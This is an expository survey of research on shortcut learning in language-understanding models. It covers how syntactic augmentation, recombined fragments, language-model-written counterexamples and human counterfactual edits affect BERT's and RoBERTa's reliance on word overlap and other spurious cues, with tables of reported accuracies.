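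McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to BERT's training data. BERT then scored 100% in all six categories. To check whether it had memorised the templates, they repeated the training without some of them. BERT still got 100% of the swapped sentences right when it had not trained on any. But when the training set included passive premises only in pairs that were not entailed, BERT scored 0% on entailed pairs with passive premises, all of which it had answered correctly before augmentation. It had probably learned to answer "no" whenever the premise was passive.

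### Adding swapped and passive sentences

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) used far fewer examples and made them from MNLI's own sentences, which differ from the HANS templates in vocabulary and style. The most successful method paired a sentence with a copy whose subject and object were swapped, and labelled the pair neutral. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not imply that 16 El Grecos contain the collection. Some labels were wrong, because "the buyer met the seller" does imply "the seller met the buyer", but this did no visible harm.

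Min and colleagues also made passive versions of the source sentences. Each source sentence gave one entailed pair, with the correct passive as the hypothesis, and one non-entailed pair, with a passive that reversed the roles. The added sets had 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs, and the largest was about 0.3% of the training data. They ran the best method 15 times at each size and the others five times, and compared them with 100 runs without augmentation. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84% throughout.

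The table shows average accuracy on HANS pairs that are not entailed, after training with swapped sentences.

| Type of HANS pair | None added | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunction | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
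| Subsequence (all types) | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Constituent (all types) | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

About 400 added examples were enough for perfect accuracy on swapped sentences. Accuracy also rose on constructions absent from the added data, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", which does not imply that the banker called the tourists. It rose much less on the subsequence and constituent pairs. Tripling the added set from 405 to 1,215 examples did not consistently help.

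Accuracy on passive sentences barely improved, and training BERT on passives did not help. It scored 1% on the HANS passives with 1,215 passive pairs added, the same as with none. Shuffling the words of both sentences in a pair and assigning a random label also failed, so BERT needed examples in which word order changed the answer predictably.

The result for passive training is weaker evidence than it looks. Min and colleagues always put the passive in the hypothesis, whereas the HANS pairs have it in the premise. Their passive hypotheses also contained words such as "by" that the active premise usually lacked, so the pairs seldom had full overlap and did little to contradict the shortcut that HANS tests. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned to attend to word order only when "by" was present.

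### Did BERT begin to use grammar?

Min and colleagues propose two explanations for BERT's original failure. The Missed Connection Hypothesis is that BERT already represents the relevant grammar, but training on MNLI does little to make it use that grammar for inference. If so, training on a few examples of one construction should also improve BERT's performance on others. The Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis is that BERT's representations lack this grammar, so each construction would need many examples of its own. They conclude that the first explanation holds for most of the overlap pairs and that the second may hold for passives.

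BERT may instead have learned a new shortcut. All the swapped pairs had the same words in a different order and the same label, so the rule "same words, different order, not entailed" fits them without distinguishing subject from object. That rule also works for the HANS pairs with prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions, because the hypotheses that do not follow from the premise rearrange its words. But it gives the wrong answer for passives. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", although the nouns are in the same order. It does imply "The managers helped the senators", which reverses them.

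Accuracy on entailed pairs helps distinguish between the two interpretations. The next table shows how often BERT answered "entailment" before augmentation and after the largest set of swaps, calculated from Min and colleagues' scores.

| Type of HANS pair | When entailed | When not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 100% → 86% | 59% → 11% |
| Relative clause | 99% → 89% | 67% → 17% |
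| Passive | 100% → 67% | 99% → 87% |
| Subsequence (all types) | 99% → 85% | 95% → 77% |

For prepositional phrases and relative clauses, BERT became much better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. For subsequences, it mostly just answered "entailment" less often overall. For passives, it ended up accepting the wrong hypothesis more often than the right one, as the word-order rule predicts.

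That rule can't explain all of the results. "The managers heard the secretary resigned" does not entail "The managers heard the secretary", and accuracy on pairs like this rose from 2% to 50% even though the hypothesis keeps the premise's word order. Accuracy also fell on some entailed pairs that keep the order. BERT may have learned a mixture of grammar, word order and a general tendency to predict non-entailment.

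A direct test would add pairs that are entailed despite a change in word order. Min and colleagues came close to this with a set that combined swaps and passives. With 405 examples, the combined set gave 92% accuracy on entailed overlap pairs and 64% on non-entailed ones, compared with 77% and 71% for swaps alone. They rank swaps alone higher because they judge the methods mainly by pairs that are not entailed. On HANS as a whole, the combined set did slightly better (65% against 63%), though with only five runs. The four-rule example would suggest this result, since a model can still learn an easy alternative rule if the added examples all have the same answer.

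### Differences between training runs

This kind of comparison needs many runs because chance strongly affects HANS scores. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on MNLI, from 0% to 66% on swapped sentences in HANS, and from 0% to 4% on passives in HANS.

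The 53% average that Min and colleagues got with 101 swapped examples is thus within the range that a run with no swapped examples can reach by chance, but perfect accuracy with 405 is well outside it. The small gain on passives also exceeds anything in the 100 ordinary runs, so it is probably real, whatever its cause.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many solutions that fit the data about equally well, and that small accidents determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later support for this from Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of possible weights where the training loss is low, separated from other basins by higher loss.

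More recent methods have not removed the variation between runs. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that ordinarily trained BERT averaged 9.5% accuracy over three runs on lexical overlap pairs that are not entailed. The best method that preserved accuracy on entailed pairs averaged 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

The mix of training sentences can make the outcome unpredictable. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Every training question fitted both rules, but the test questions fitted only the correct one.

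Qin and colleagues also trained the models to copy statements, and varied which kinds they copied. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn example. Linguists call this centre embedding. In others, the extra clause came at the end. Each version of the experiment had 50 runs. The models failed to learn the correct rule in all 50 runs when none of the copied statements were centre-embedded, but strongly favoured it when all of them were.

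This is one of the clearest cases of added data instilling a preference in the strict sense. The copied sentences do not determine how to form a question, but they changed which rule the models applied to questions where the training data allowed more than one.

Mixtures of the two kinds of sentence gave less reliable results. Accuracy on ordinary questions was always perfect, but in many runs accuracy on the test questions swung up and down throughout training. The runs that settled ended near 100% or 0%, and some mixtures produced both outcomes from the same data.

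The number of distinct sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than 5 among the copied centre-embedded sentences, the models applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen. Between 5 and 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned the correct rule. Qin and colleagues used a vocabulary of only 72 words and caution that the findings may not extend to larger models. Still, their results suggest that adding a modest number of counterexamples may leave to chance which rule a model learns, and that the variety of the added examples matters as well as their number.

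### Word overlap inside the trained model

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested a related set of methods that change the training objective instead of adding examples. The model learns less from pairs that a deliberately simple model already answers by shortcut. The best of these methods raised BERT's accuracy on lexical overlap pairs that are not entailed from 39% to 75%. Word overlap also became easier for a probe to read from the model's activations, whereas one might expect successful augmentation to make it harder to detect.

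Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain this by dividing shortcut features according to two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed, in an example that has both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in an example that has neither.

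They call any feature with low sufficiency spurious. A director's name in a film review has both low sufficiency and low necessity, so a model should ignore it. Word overlap is not sufficient either, but it has high necessity. In an entailed pair such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor", replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis usually removes the entailment, so a good model has to keep track of which words match.

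Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction by balancing MNLI, discarding examples until the feature no longer predicted the label. Their irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks, which they had added mostly to examples labeled neutral. They measured extractability by compression, the number of bits needed to send the feature's labels without a model divided by the number needed with a probe. Higher compression means the feature is easier to extract.

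| Feature | Compression, original data | Compression, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 47.6 | 10.2 |

Balancing made the exclamation marks much harder to read from the model's activations but left overlap as readable as before. Erasing overlap from the activations sharply reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment, while erasing the exclamation marks had little effect. A shortcut that remains readable therefore doesn't show that augmentation failed, at least where the task requires the feature. The model may be combining it with other features, as a reader combines "not" with the words around it.

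The same analysis makes HANS results harder to interpret. BERT scored 13% on the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 83% on non-entailed MNLI pairs that shared more than 80% of their words. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS also requires knowledge of constructions rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". Some failures on HANS may therefore reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on word overlap.

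Removing the correlation between word overlap and the label also did not make models equally good on high-overlap and low-overlap pairs. When Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on high-overlap pairs, with the labels balanced, it did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailed ones. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) reports a similar gap in models trained with debiasing objectives. These methods improved accuracy on full-overlap pairs that were not entailed, but they did not reduce the reverse error, in which a model predicts no entailment because the sentences share few words. Correcting that error requires attention to intended-only cases, where one sentence follows from another in different words.

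### Recombining sentence fragments

Augmentation has worked better when the aim was to make models reuse familiar parts in new combinations. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) proposed a method for this called GECA. It finds two fragments that appear in the same context somewhere in the training data, then substitutes one for the other elsewhere. From "The cat sang", "The wug sang" and "The cat daxed", it produces "The wug daxed". The fragments can have gaps, so "picks ... up" can replace "puts ... down". They can also span an input and its output, so GECA can change both together.

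The main test was SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training data contained "jump" only as a command on its own, and the test used it in longer commands. A recurrent network scored 0% on this version, and 87% after GECA added 395 examples to the original 12,620. In another version, which tested new uses of "around right", accuracy rose from 0% to 82%.

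Direct coverage explains little of this, because only 5% of the test examples for "jump" and 1% of those for "around right" appeared in the augmented training sets. The added data did introduce many of the word pairings that the "jump" test required. But all the pairings for "around right" were already present before augmentation, so the network must have learned something more general about how the phrase combines with others.

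GECA depends on evidence in the original data. Three examples, in which "run", "walk" and "look" each stand alone as commands, allowed it to treat "jump" as another verb. Without them, it would have generated no new uses of "jump", and Andreas notes that accuracy would have stayed at zero.

Results on less artificial tasks were mixed. When a model had to turn questions about US geography into database queries, GECA raised accuracy from 39% to 49% on a test that required new query structures, but left it at 68% on one that did not. GECA had no effect on a similar dataset about academic papers. Andreas attributes this to the dataset's queries, which seldom reuse smaller queries as parts, so recombination could add little.

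*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) reports that GECA lowered performance on a version of SCAN whose commands refer to objects in a scene. GECA added scenes in which a red square was the target, but no commands that mentioned a red square. *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023) notes that this test used an older type of network and applied GECA to only part of each example, so it may understate what the method can do.

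Generating valid examples was easier with GECA than with the swapped sentences because SCAN has a tiny vocabulary and a strict grammar. A substitution that looks valid in SCAN usually is. When Andreas applied GECA to Wikipedia text, only 51 of 100 generated sentences made acceptable sense.

### Counterexamples written by language models

Language models can produce inference examples in bulk, but volume alone does not supply the missing cases. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI, had a second copy of the model write new pairs in the same style, and trained the first copy further on up to 73,080 of them. This had no consistent effect on the overlap shortcut, although they had expected it to strengthen the shortcut. Training on extra MNLI pairs instead usually gave better HANS scores. When they selected generated pairs so that overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on HANS pairs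 with overlap but no entailment fell towards zero.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) explicitly asked an LLM for counterexamples to a different shortcut, predicting the label from words in the hypothesis alone. In SNLI, an inference dataset built from image captions, all 1,784 hypotheses containing "nobody is" are contradictions. The model ELECTRA-Small reached 61.6% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, compared with about 33% for guessing.

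The procedure selected pairs containing any of the 20 two-word phrases that best predicted the labels. It kept each hypothesis fixed, and GPT-5-mini changed a few words of the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", for example, it changed a premise about two boys on a trampoline to put them indoors. Two language models checked each result, and Román Jaimes discarded any that either model rejected. This left 14,631 new pairs for training.

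The main measure was consistency, the share of cases in which the model labels both the original and the edited version correctly. It rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. The edits change the label but not the hypothesis, so a model that uses only the hypothesis scores zero, and the gain must come from better use of the premise. Fine-tuning on the original and edited pairs alone lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of other SNLI pairs, redrawn on each pass through the data, kept accuracy on ordinary examples at 88.4% with the same consistency.

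This is the weakest of the three tests because the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs and targeted the same kind of phrase. Part of the gain may come from the model learning how GPT-5-mini edits captions. Román Jaimes reported one score per condition, without the spread across runs, which was large on HANS, and did not test whether the model relied less on shared words after training.

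## Small edits that change the correct answer

Román Jaimes used a language model to make label-changing edits. Kaushik and colleagues instead recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, to revise film reviews and inference pairs. This method is more ambitious than adding counterexamples to a known shortcut, because nobody has to know which shortcuts the data contain. Editors only need to know what makes a review positive, or what makes one sentence follow from another.

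### How the edits are supposed to work

The sentiment training set had 1,707 reviews and one edited version of each. Some editors swapped adjectives. Others added a few words, so that a fictional world became "supposed to be fantastic", or put quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm. Two people edited each review, and the researchers kept one version at random. Most reviews evidently have many possible minimal edits, since the two editors often changed different words. Of the positions that either editor changed, both changed about 26% on average, and only 16% in the longest reviews.

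The inference training set started from 1,666 SNLI pairs. For each of the two labels a pair did not already have, editors wrote one version that changed only the premise and one that changed only the hypothesis, which gave four edited versions of every pair. For example, an editor kept the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" but changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which changed the label from entailment to contradiction. Other workers checked the new labels. With the originals, the set had about 8,300 pairs.

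Kaushik and colleagues justify the method in causal terms. They call a feature spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. In the original reviews, for example, "horror" predicted a negative rating and "romantic" a positive one. Editors reverse a review's sentiment but leave its genre words alone, so those words no longer predict the rating when the original and edited reviews are combined.

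In a follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues offer an explanation for why a model would use a word like "horror". They describe a linear model with two features that share a hidden cause, where only the first feature affects the label. The model gives the second feature no weight if the first is measured exactly, but some weight if the measurement is noisy, because the second feature carries information about what the noise has hidden. They argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text acts like measurement noise. This fits the finding of Lovering and colleagues that models rely on a shortcut when the intended feature is harder to extract.

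### What the original study found

The sentiment results were good, including on reviews from other sources. The table compares models trained on the same number of reviews, about 3,400.

| Model and training data | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, originals only | 80.4% | 59.6% | 65.9% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| LSTM, originals and edits | 81.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
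| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, originals and edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of model on the three outside sources, and the edits helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT gained less than the LSTM, and they suggest this is because BERT had already been trained on a large amount of text in which the shortcuts might not hold.

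For inference, the only test sets were SNLI and edited SNLI pairs. BERT trained on the 8,300 original and edited pairs scored 64.6% on pairs with edited premises. It scored 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and 54.3% after training on the full SNLI training set of about 500,000. The edits also made the hypothesis much less informative by itself. On ordinary SNLI, a model given only hypotheses scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the mixed set. But the edited test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, so success on them shows little about other kinds of input.

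To check whether people had identified the right words, the follow-up paper replaced words in the training data with random ones. Randomising the words that people had marked as decisive lowered a linear sentiment classifier's accuracy by about 11% on film reviews and 29% on Yelp reviews. Randomising the other words instead lowered accuracy by about 10% on film reviews but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp. On the inference task, randomising the decisive words lowered accuracy on outside datasets by 21% to 32%, while randomising the other words lowered it by 2% to 6%. People had evidently found words that mattered, but the experiment does not show that they had found all of them.

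### Edited examples against ordinary ones

Huang and colleagues ran a test that the original inference study lacked. They trained RoBERTa on one of three sets: the 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or only the 1,700 original pairs the editors had started from. They tested each version on MNLI, whose sentences come from ten varied sources.

The edited set gave better accuracy than the 1,700 originals alone, but about the same accuracy as an equal number of ordinary pairs. The edited and ordinary sets also gave similar results on most of the diagnostic tests.

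The exception was a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the correct label, but it contains a negation, which models tend to treat as a sign of contradiction. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the edited set than on either of the other sets, including the much smaller set of originals, so adding the edits had made it less robust to this shortcut. Huang and colleagues suggest that the editors had strengthened an association between negation and contradiction that was already in the data.

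They also counted distinct four-word sequences. The ordinary set had about 60,200, the edited set 42,500 and the originals 21,500. A minimal edit repeats most of its source, so each edited example adds less new language than a freshly written one. This may offset whatever a model learns from the edits about the intended feature.

The sentiment and inference results are compatible. A few kinds of edit may cover most of what makes a review positive, and a word like "excellent" means much the same in a film review as in a restaurant review. Inference depends on numbers, negation, word meanings, grammar and background knowledge, and a small set of edits could easily miss some of these.

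### Question answering and the price of an edit

Huang and colleagues cite Khashabi and colleagues as finding little benefit from edited examples when dataset size and cost are equal, and later papers have cited the study similarly. Khashabi and colleagues themselves drew a more favourable conclusion, because they expected edits to cost less than new examples.

Crowdworkers edited questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs of text. They changed up to four words of a question, usually to reverse the answer, and kept making new versions until a trained RoBERTa model had low confidence in its answer to one. Other workers then checked the answers to the edited questions. This process expanded about 4,000 original questions into a set of 17,000.

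The comparison holds the budget fixed. Suppose a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r units. A group of c questions, made up of one new question and its edits, then costs 1 + (c − 1)r. With a budget of 1,500 units and groups of four:

| Cost of an edit (r) | Cost of a group | Groups | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2.0 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | about 536 | about 2,140 |
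| 1 | 4.0 | 375 | 1,500 |

Without edits, the same budget buys 1,500 new questions. When an edit cost 0.6 times as much as a new question, RoBERTa did 9% better with the edited set on questions edited by experts, and 4.5% better on MultiRC, a dataset from a different source. It did about as well with either set on ordinary BoolQ questions. When edits cost as much as new questions, the amount of editing made no difference on two of the three tests. Editing is still useful where new material is scarce, since a set with a quarter as many independent questions worked about as well. But the test sets were small. MultiRC had only 260 questions, so a gain of 4.5% is about 12 questions.

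Khashabi and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the full datasets. The ordinary and edited training sets are almost the same size, at about 9,400 and 9,700 questions.

| Training set | Ordinary BoolQ | Crowd-edited BoolQ | Expert-edited BoolQ | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.1% | 68.7% | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| Edited | 78.6% | 78.4% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| Both | 85.5% | 81.1% | 76.4% | 78.8% |

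Training on the edited set alone raised accuracy on crowdworkers' edits by about 10 points but slightly lowered it on experts' edits. This suggests that the model had partly learned how crowdworkers edit. However, the model also improved on MultiRC. Training on the combined set gave the best results on three of the four tests, but that set also had twice as much data.

The method's practical value therefore depends on what an edit costs, and the evidence on this is poor. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question, a third of the $0.60 they estimated as the typical price of a new one. They used an estimate because they did not know what BoolQ's questions had cost. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision, plus $0.15 for each check of an inference label.

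Huang and colleagues assume instead that edits and new examples take about the same time. They rely on Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, who had professional annotators write inference examples in several ways. Some started with an empty text box, and others edited a sentence already in the box. Both methods took 3 to 4 minutes to produce the three examples for each prompt. The researchers had expected editing to be faster.

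This doesn't directly measure how long label-changing edits take, because the annotators turned a copy of the premise, or a similar sentence, into a hypothesis, whereas Kaushik's editors revised a finished example to give it a different label. Kaushik's editors took about 4 minutes per revised sentence in pilot studies, compared with Bowman's rate of roughly a minute per new example. Those figures would mean that edits take much longer than new examples, but the two studies used different workers and instructions. The ratio probably varies by task. Questions about a long paragraph may be quick to edit because the worker has already read the paragraph.

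Bowman and colleagues also found that removing a shortcut from the data does not always produce a more useful model. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 57.9% on examples that annotators wrote from scratch and 40.4% on examples they made by editing the premise. But when RoBERTa trained on these examples before learning eight other language tasks, its average score was higher with the examples written from scratch (72.2) than with the edited ones (69.6). Without this training, it scored 67.3.

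### Why incomplete edits can do harm

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. Their argument starts from a linear model in which an example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and two groups of features:

intended features: x_r = yμ_r + noise

shortcut features: x_s = yμ_s + noise

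The vectors μ_r and μ_s give the features' average values when the label is +1. The noise is Gaussian and independent across features. The relation between x_r and the label stays the same at test time, but the relation between x_s and the label can change. Both groups predict the label in training, so a linear model fit by least squares gives weight to both.

Now suppose an editor changes the label from y to −y by moving all the intended features to where they would be, on average, under the new label. This means adding −2yμ_r to x_r and leaving x_s alone. Every shortcut value then appears twice, once with each label. The covariance between the shortcut features and the label is μ_s in the original examples and −μ_s in the edited ones, so it averages to zero. The covariance between the shortcut and intended features cancels in the same way, so the shortcut cannot help indirectly either.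 Least squares therefore gives the shortcut features zero weight and the intended features the weights they would have without the shortcut. Complete edits produce this robust solution even though nobody has identified the shortcut.

Editors may change only some of the intended features (x_r1) and leave the rest (x_r2) alone. Like the shortcut features, x_r2 then keeps its value in each edited example while the label flips. Its covariance with the label also cancels, so the model gives x_r2 zero weight even though it is a valid feature.

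Joshi and He illustrate this with a premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. An editor can make the hypothesis contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two children" to "three children". If every editor changes the verb, the model learns to rely only on verbs and misses contradictions in number. A model trained on ordinary data might have learned to use both the verb and the number.

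Their proposition gives a condition under which incomplete edits are worse than no augmentation. It measures error as the average squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the robust model, on test data where the shortcut carries no information. The noise has variance 1, and μ_r and μ_s each have length 1. The squared length of μ_r1, written m here, is then the share of the total intended signal that the editors change. According to the proposition, incomplete edits give a larger error than no augmentation if

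m < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

By this figure, editors could change three quarters of the intended signal and still leave the model with a higher error than no edits would. Solving the model directly from the stated assumptions gives a lower threshold. The error is 1/6 without augmentation and (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)) with incomplete edits, and these are equal at m = 0.5. The published figure may use a different convention for the variances, but under either threshold, editing too little of the intended signal is worse than not editing at all.

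This changes the conclusion from the four-rule example, which had only one intended feature. There, label-changing edits could single out the intended rule as long as editors changed only that feature. When there are several intended features, the edits also have to cover all of them, though not all in the same example. If some editors change the verb and others change the number, the dataset gives the model evidence that both matter.

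### Tests with one kind of edit at a time

To test the argument on real text, Joshi and He used grammatical rules to sort Kaushik's inference edits into six types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type, then tested it on every type. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Training edits | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
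|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pairs) | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on word replacements or insertions raised accuracy on the same type of edit and usually lowered it on the others. Training on insertions caused the largest loss, reducing accuracy on negation edits from 69.3% to 55.0%. Training on phrase replacements lowered accuracy less, probably because that category is broad and overlaps with the others. On changes of number and negation, training on any single type of edit gave lower accuracy than training on ordinary pairs.

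The losses were much smaller in a parallel experiment on BoolQ. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit that Joshi and He tested, and training on negation edits lowered it by only 2 to 3 points on two of them. Edits made up 683 of the 9,427 training questions. The unedited questions may have kept the other intended features useful, although the change of task could also explain the smaller losses.

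Joshi and He kept the inference training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types, starting with insertions alone. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types. With all the types included, models trained on the edited set did better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

That advantage held only for small training sets, up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that size, ordinary data kept improving the model while edited data did not, presumably because new edits mostly repeated the same few types. This also explains the result of Huang and colleagues, whose training set had 8,300 examples. Adding more edited BoolQ data even worsened performance on MultiRC, which is hard to reconcile with the 6-point gain in Khashabi's full-dataset results. The two studies used different measures and a small test set.

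The benefit also depended on pretraining. BERT scored about the same on MNLI with edited data as with ordinary data (60.2% and 59.7%), but RoBERTa, which had seen more text in pretraining, scored lower with edited data (70.0% and 73.8%). A stronger model can apparently learn more of the intended features from ordinary examples, so edits that make some of those features look irrelevant reduce its accuracy more.

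The edits also strengthened existing shortcuts. Adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, and among hypotheses with a negation word, contradictions were more common in the edited data than in the originals. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data. This supports Huang and colleagues' explanation for their negation result. The link between word overlap and entailment also became stronger.

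### Editors who guess the context

An editor who knows which feature to change may still have to guess at facts the text leaves out. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) studies this problem for edits that change an irrelevant feature and keep the label. Its example is a model that judges whether a product review is helpful, a judgment that should not depend on whether the reviewer liked the product.

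Suppose 90% of reviewers are straightforward and write positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. The other 10% are sarcastic and write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like. An editor is given a positive review and has to write what the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. The author is most likely a straightforward reviewer who liked the product, so the editor writes a negative version. But if the author was sarcastic, the correct version is neutral. An editor who always assumes the most likely author never writes that neutral version, and nothing in the new data teaches the model to treat neutral and positive reviews alike.

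Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing in this way never imposes a stronger invariance than considering every possible context, and sometimes imposes a weaker one. In their numerical example, the input is X = Z + 2U, where Z is the irrelevant feature and is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. X can therefore be −3, −1, 1 or 3.

An input of 1 could come from Z = −1 and U = 1, or from Z = 1 and U = 0. The first is twice as likely, so the editor uses it and changes Z to 1, which turns the input into 3. Under the second, changing Z to −1 would have turned the input into −1. After similar edits to every input, the model has learned to treat 1 and 3 alike, and −1 and −3 alike. Edits that covered all the possibilities would have linked all four values. Without them, the model can still give different answers to the two pairs, so it can still depend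 on Z.

The proposed remedy is to suggest several plausible contexts to the editors instead of letting them choose one. Mouli and colleagues did not test this with real editors or models, so it is unknown how much such guesses matter in practice.

### Changing how the model trains on edits

Collecting more varied edits from people is expensive, so in *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) keep the existing edits and change the training method. They argue that the usual training loss makes the problem worse. When an original and its edited version have different labels, a model can separate them most easily by putting more weight on the words that differ, since the unchanged words don't distinguish the two.

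PairCFR adds a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for giving similar internal representations to examples with the same label and dissimilar ones to examples with different labels. The model has to separate each example from its edited version and also from unrelated examples with other labels, which differ from it in many ways. This should encourage it to use more features. The method also puts each original in the same training batch as its edited versions, and it minimises

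total loss = λ × contrastive loss + (1 − λ) × usual classification loss,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance.

The table shows results for inference models trained on SNLI or on Kaushik's edited version of it. The averages cover five out-of-distribution tests, including the negation test. Back-translation paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back.

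| Training data and method | BERT, average | RoBERTa, average | RoBERTa, negation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, usual loss | 52.4% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Ordinary data with back-translation, contrastive loss | 52.4% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| Edited data, usual loss | 52.7% | 63.8% | 45.8% |
| Edited data, PairCFR | 55.6% | 66.8% | 55.2% |

PairCFR reversed the harm that the edits had done to RoBERTa, but it is less clear how much the edits themselves contribute. RoBERTa did almost as well with a contrastive loss and paraphrases instead of label-changing edits, and did better on the negation test. The edits seem to add more for BERT, about 3 points.

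Much of RoBERTa's recovery came just from keeping originals and edits in the same batch. With the usual loss, this raised its average from 63.8% to 66.0% and its negation score from 45.8% to 54.4%. However, it lowered T5's average by about a point.

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of edited versions per original. As it rose from one to four, T5's average accuracy on the same tests rose from 58.6% to 64.5%. The training set also grew, from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so variety was not the only change. But training on 20,000 ordinary examples gave only 61.2%, which suggests that varied edits can improve accuracy more than a larger set of ordinary examples when the training method suits them.

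### Looser edits by language models

Other researchers have dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews with the opposite sentiment, keeping each rewrite only roughly similar to the original. In some settings, models trained on these rewrites did better than models trained on human edits, including on reviews from other sources. *COFFEQA* (2026) describes a wider move from human editors to specially trained models and then to prompted large language models.

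Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *COBA*, combine looser rewriting with an attempt to identify shortcuts automatically. Their method, CoBA, has four steps:

1. A language model breaks a text into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object.
2. Several classifiers rate how much each word affects their answers. Words that matter to most of them count as decisive, and words that matter to only a few count as suspected shortcuts.
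3. The language model rewrites the statements with decisive words to fit a new label. It keeps the statements with suspected shortcuts, and the method shuffles the rest and drops some of them.
4. The language model turns the result back into ordinary text.

Classifiers trained on similar data often learn the same shortcut, which weakens the vote. If most of them rely on "horror", CoBA will count the word as decisive and may change it along with the sentiment.

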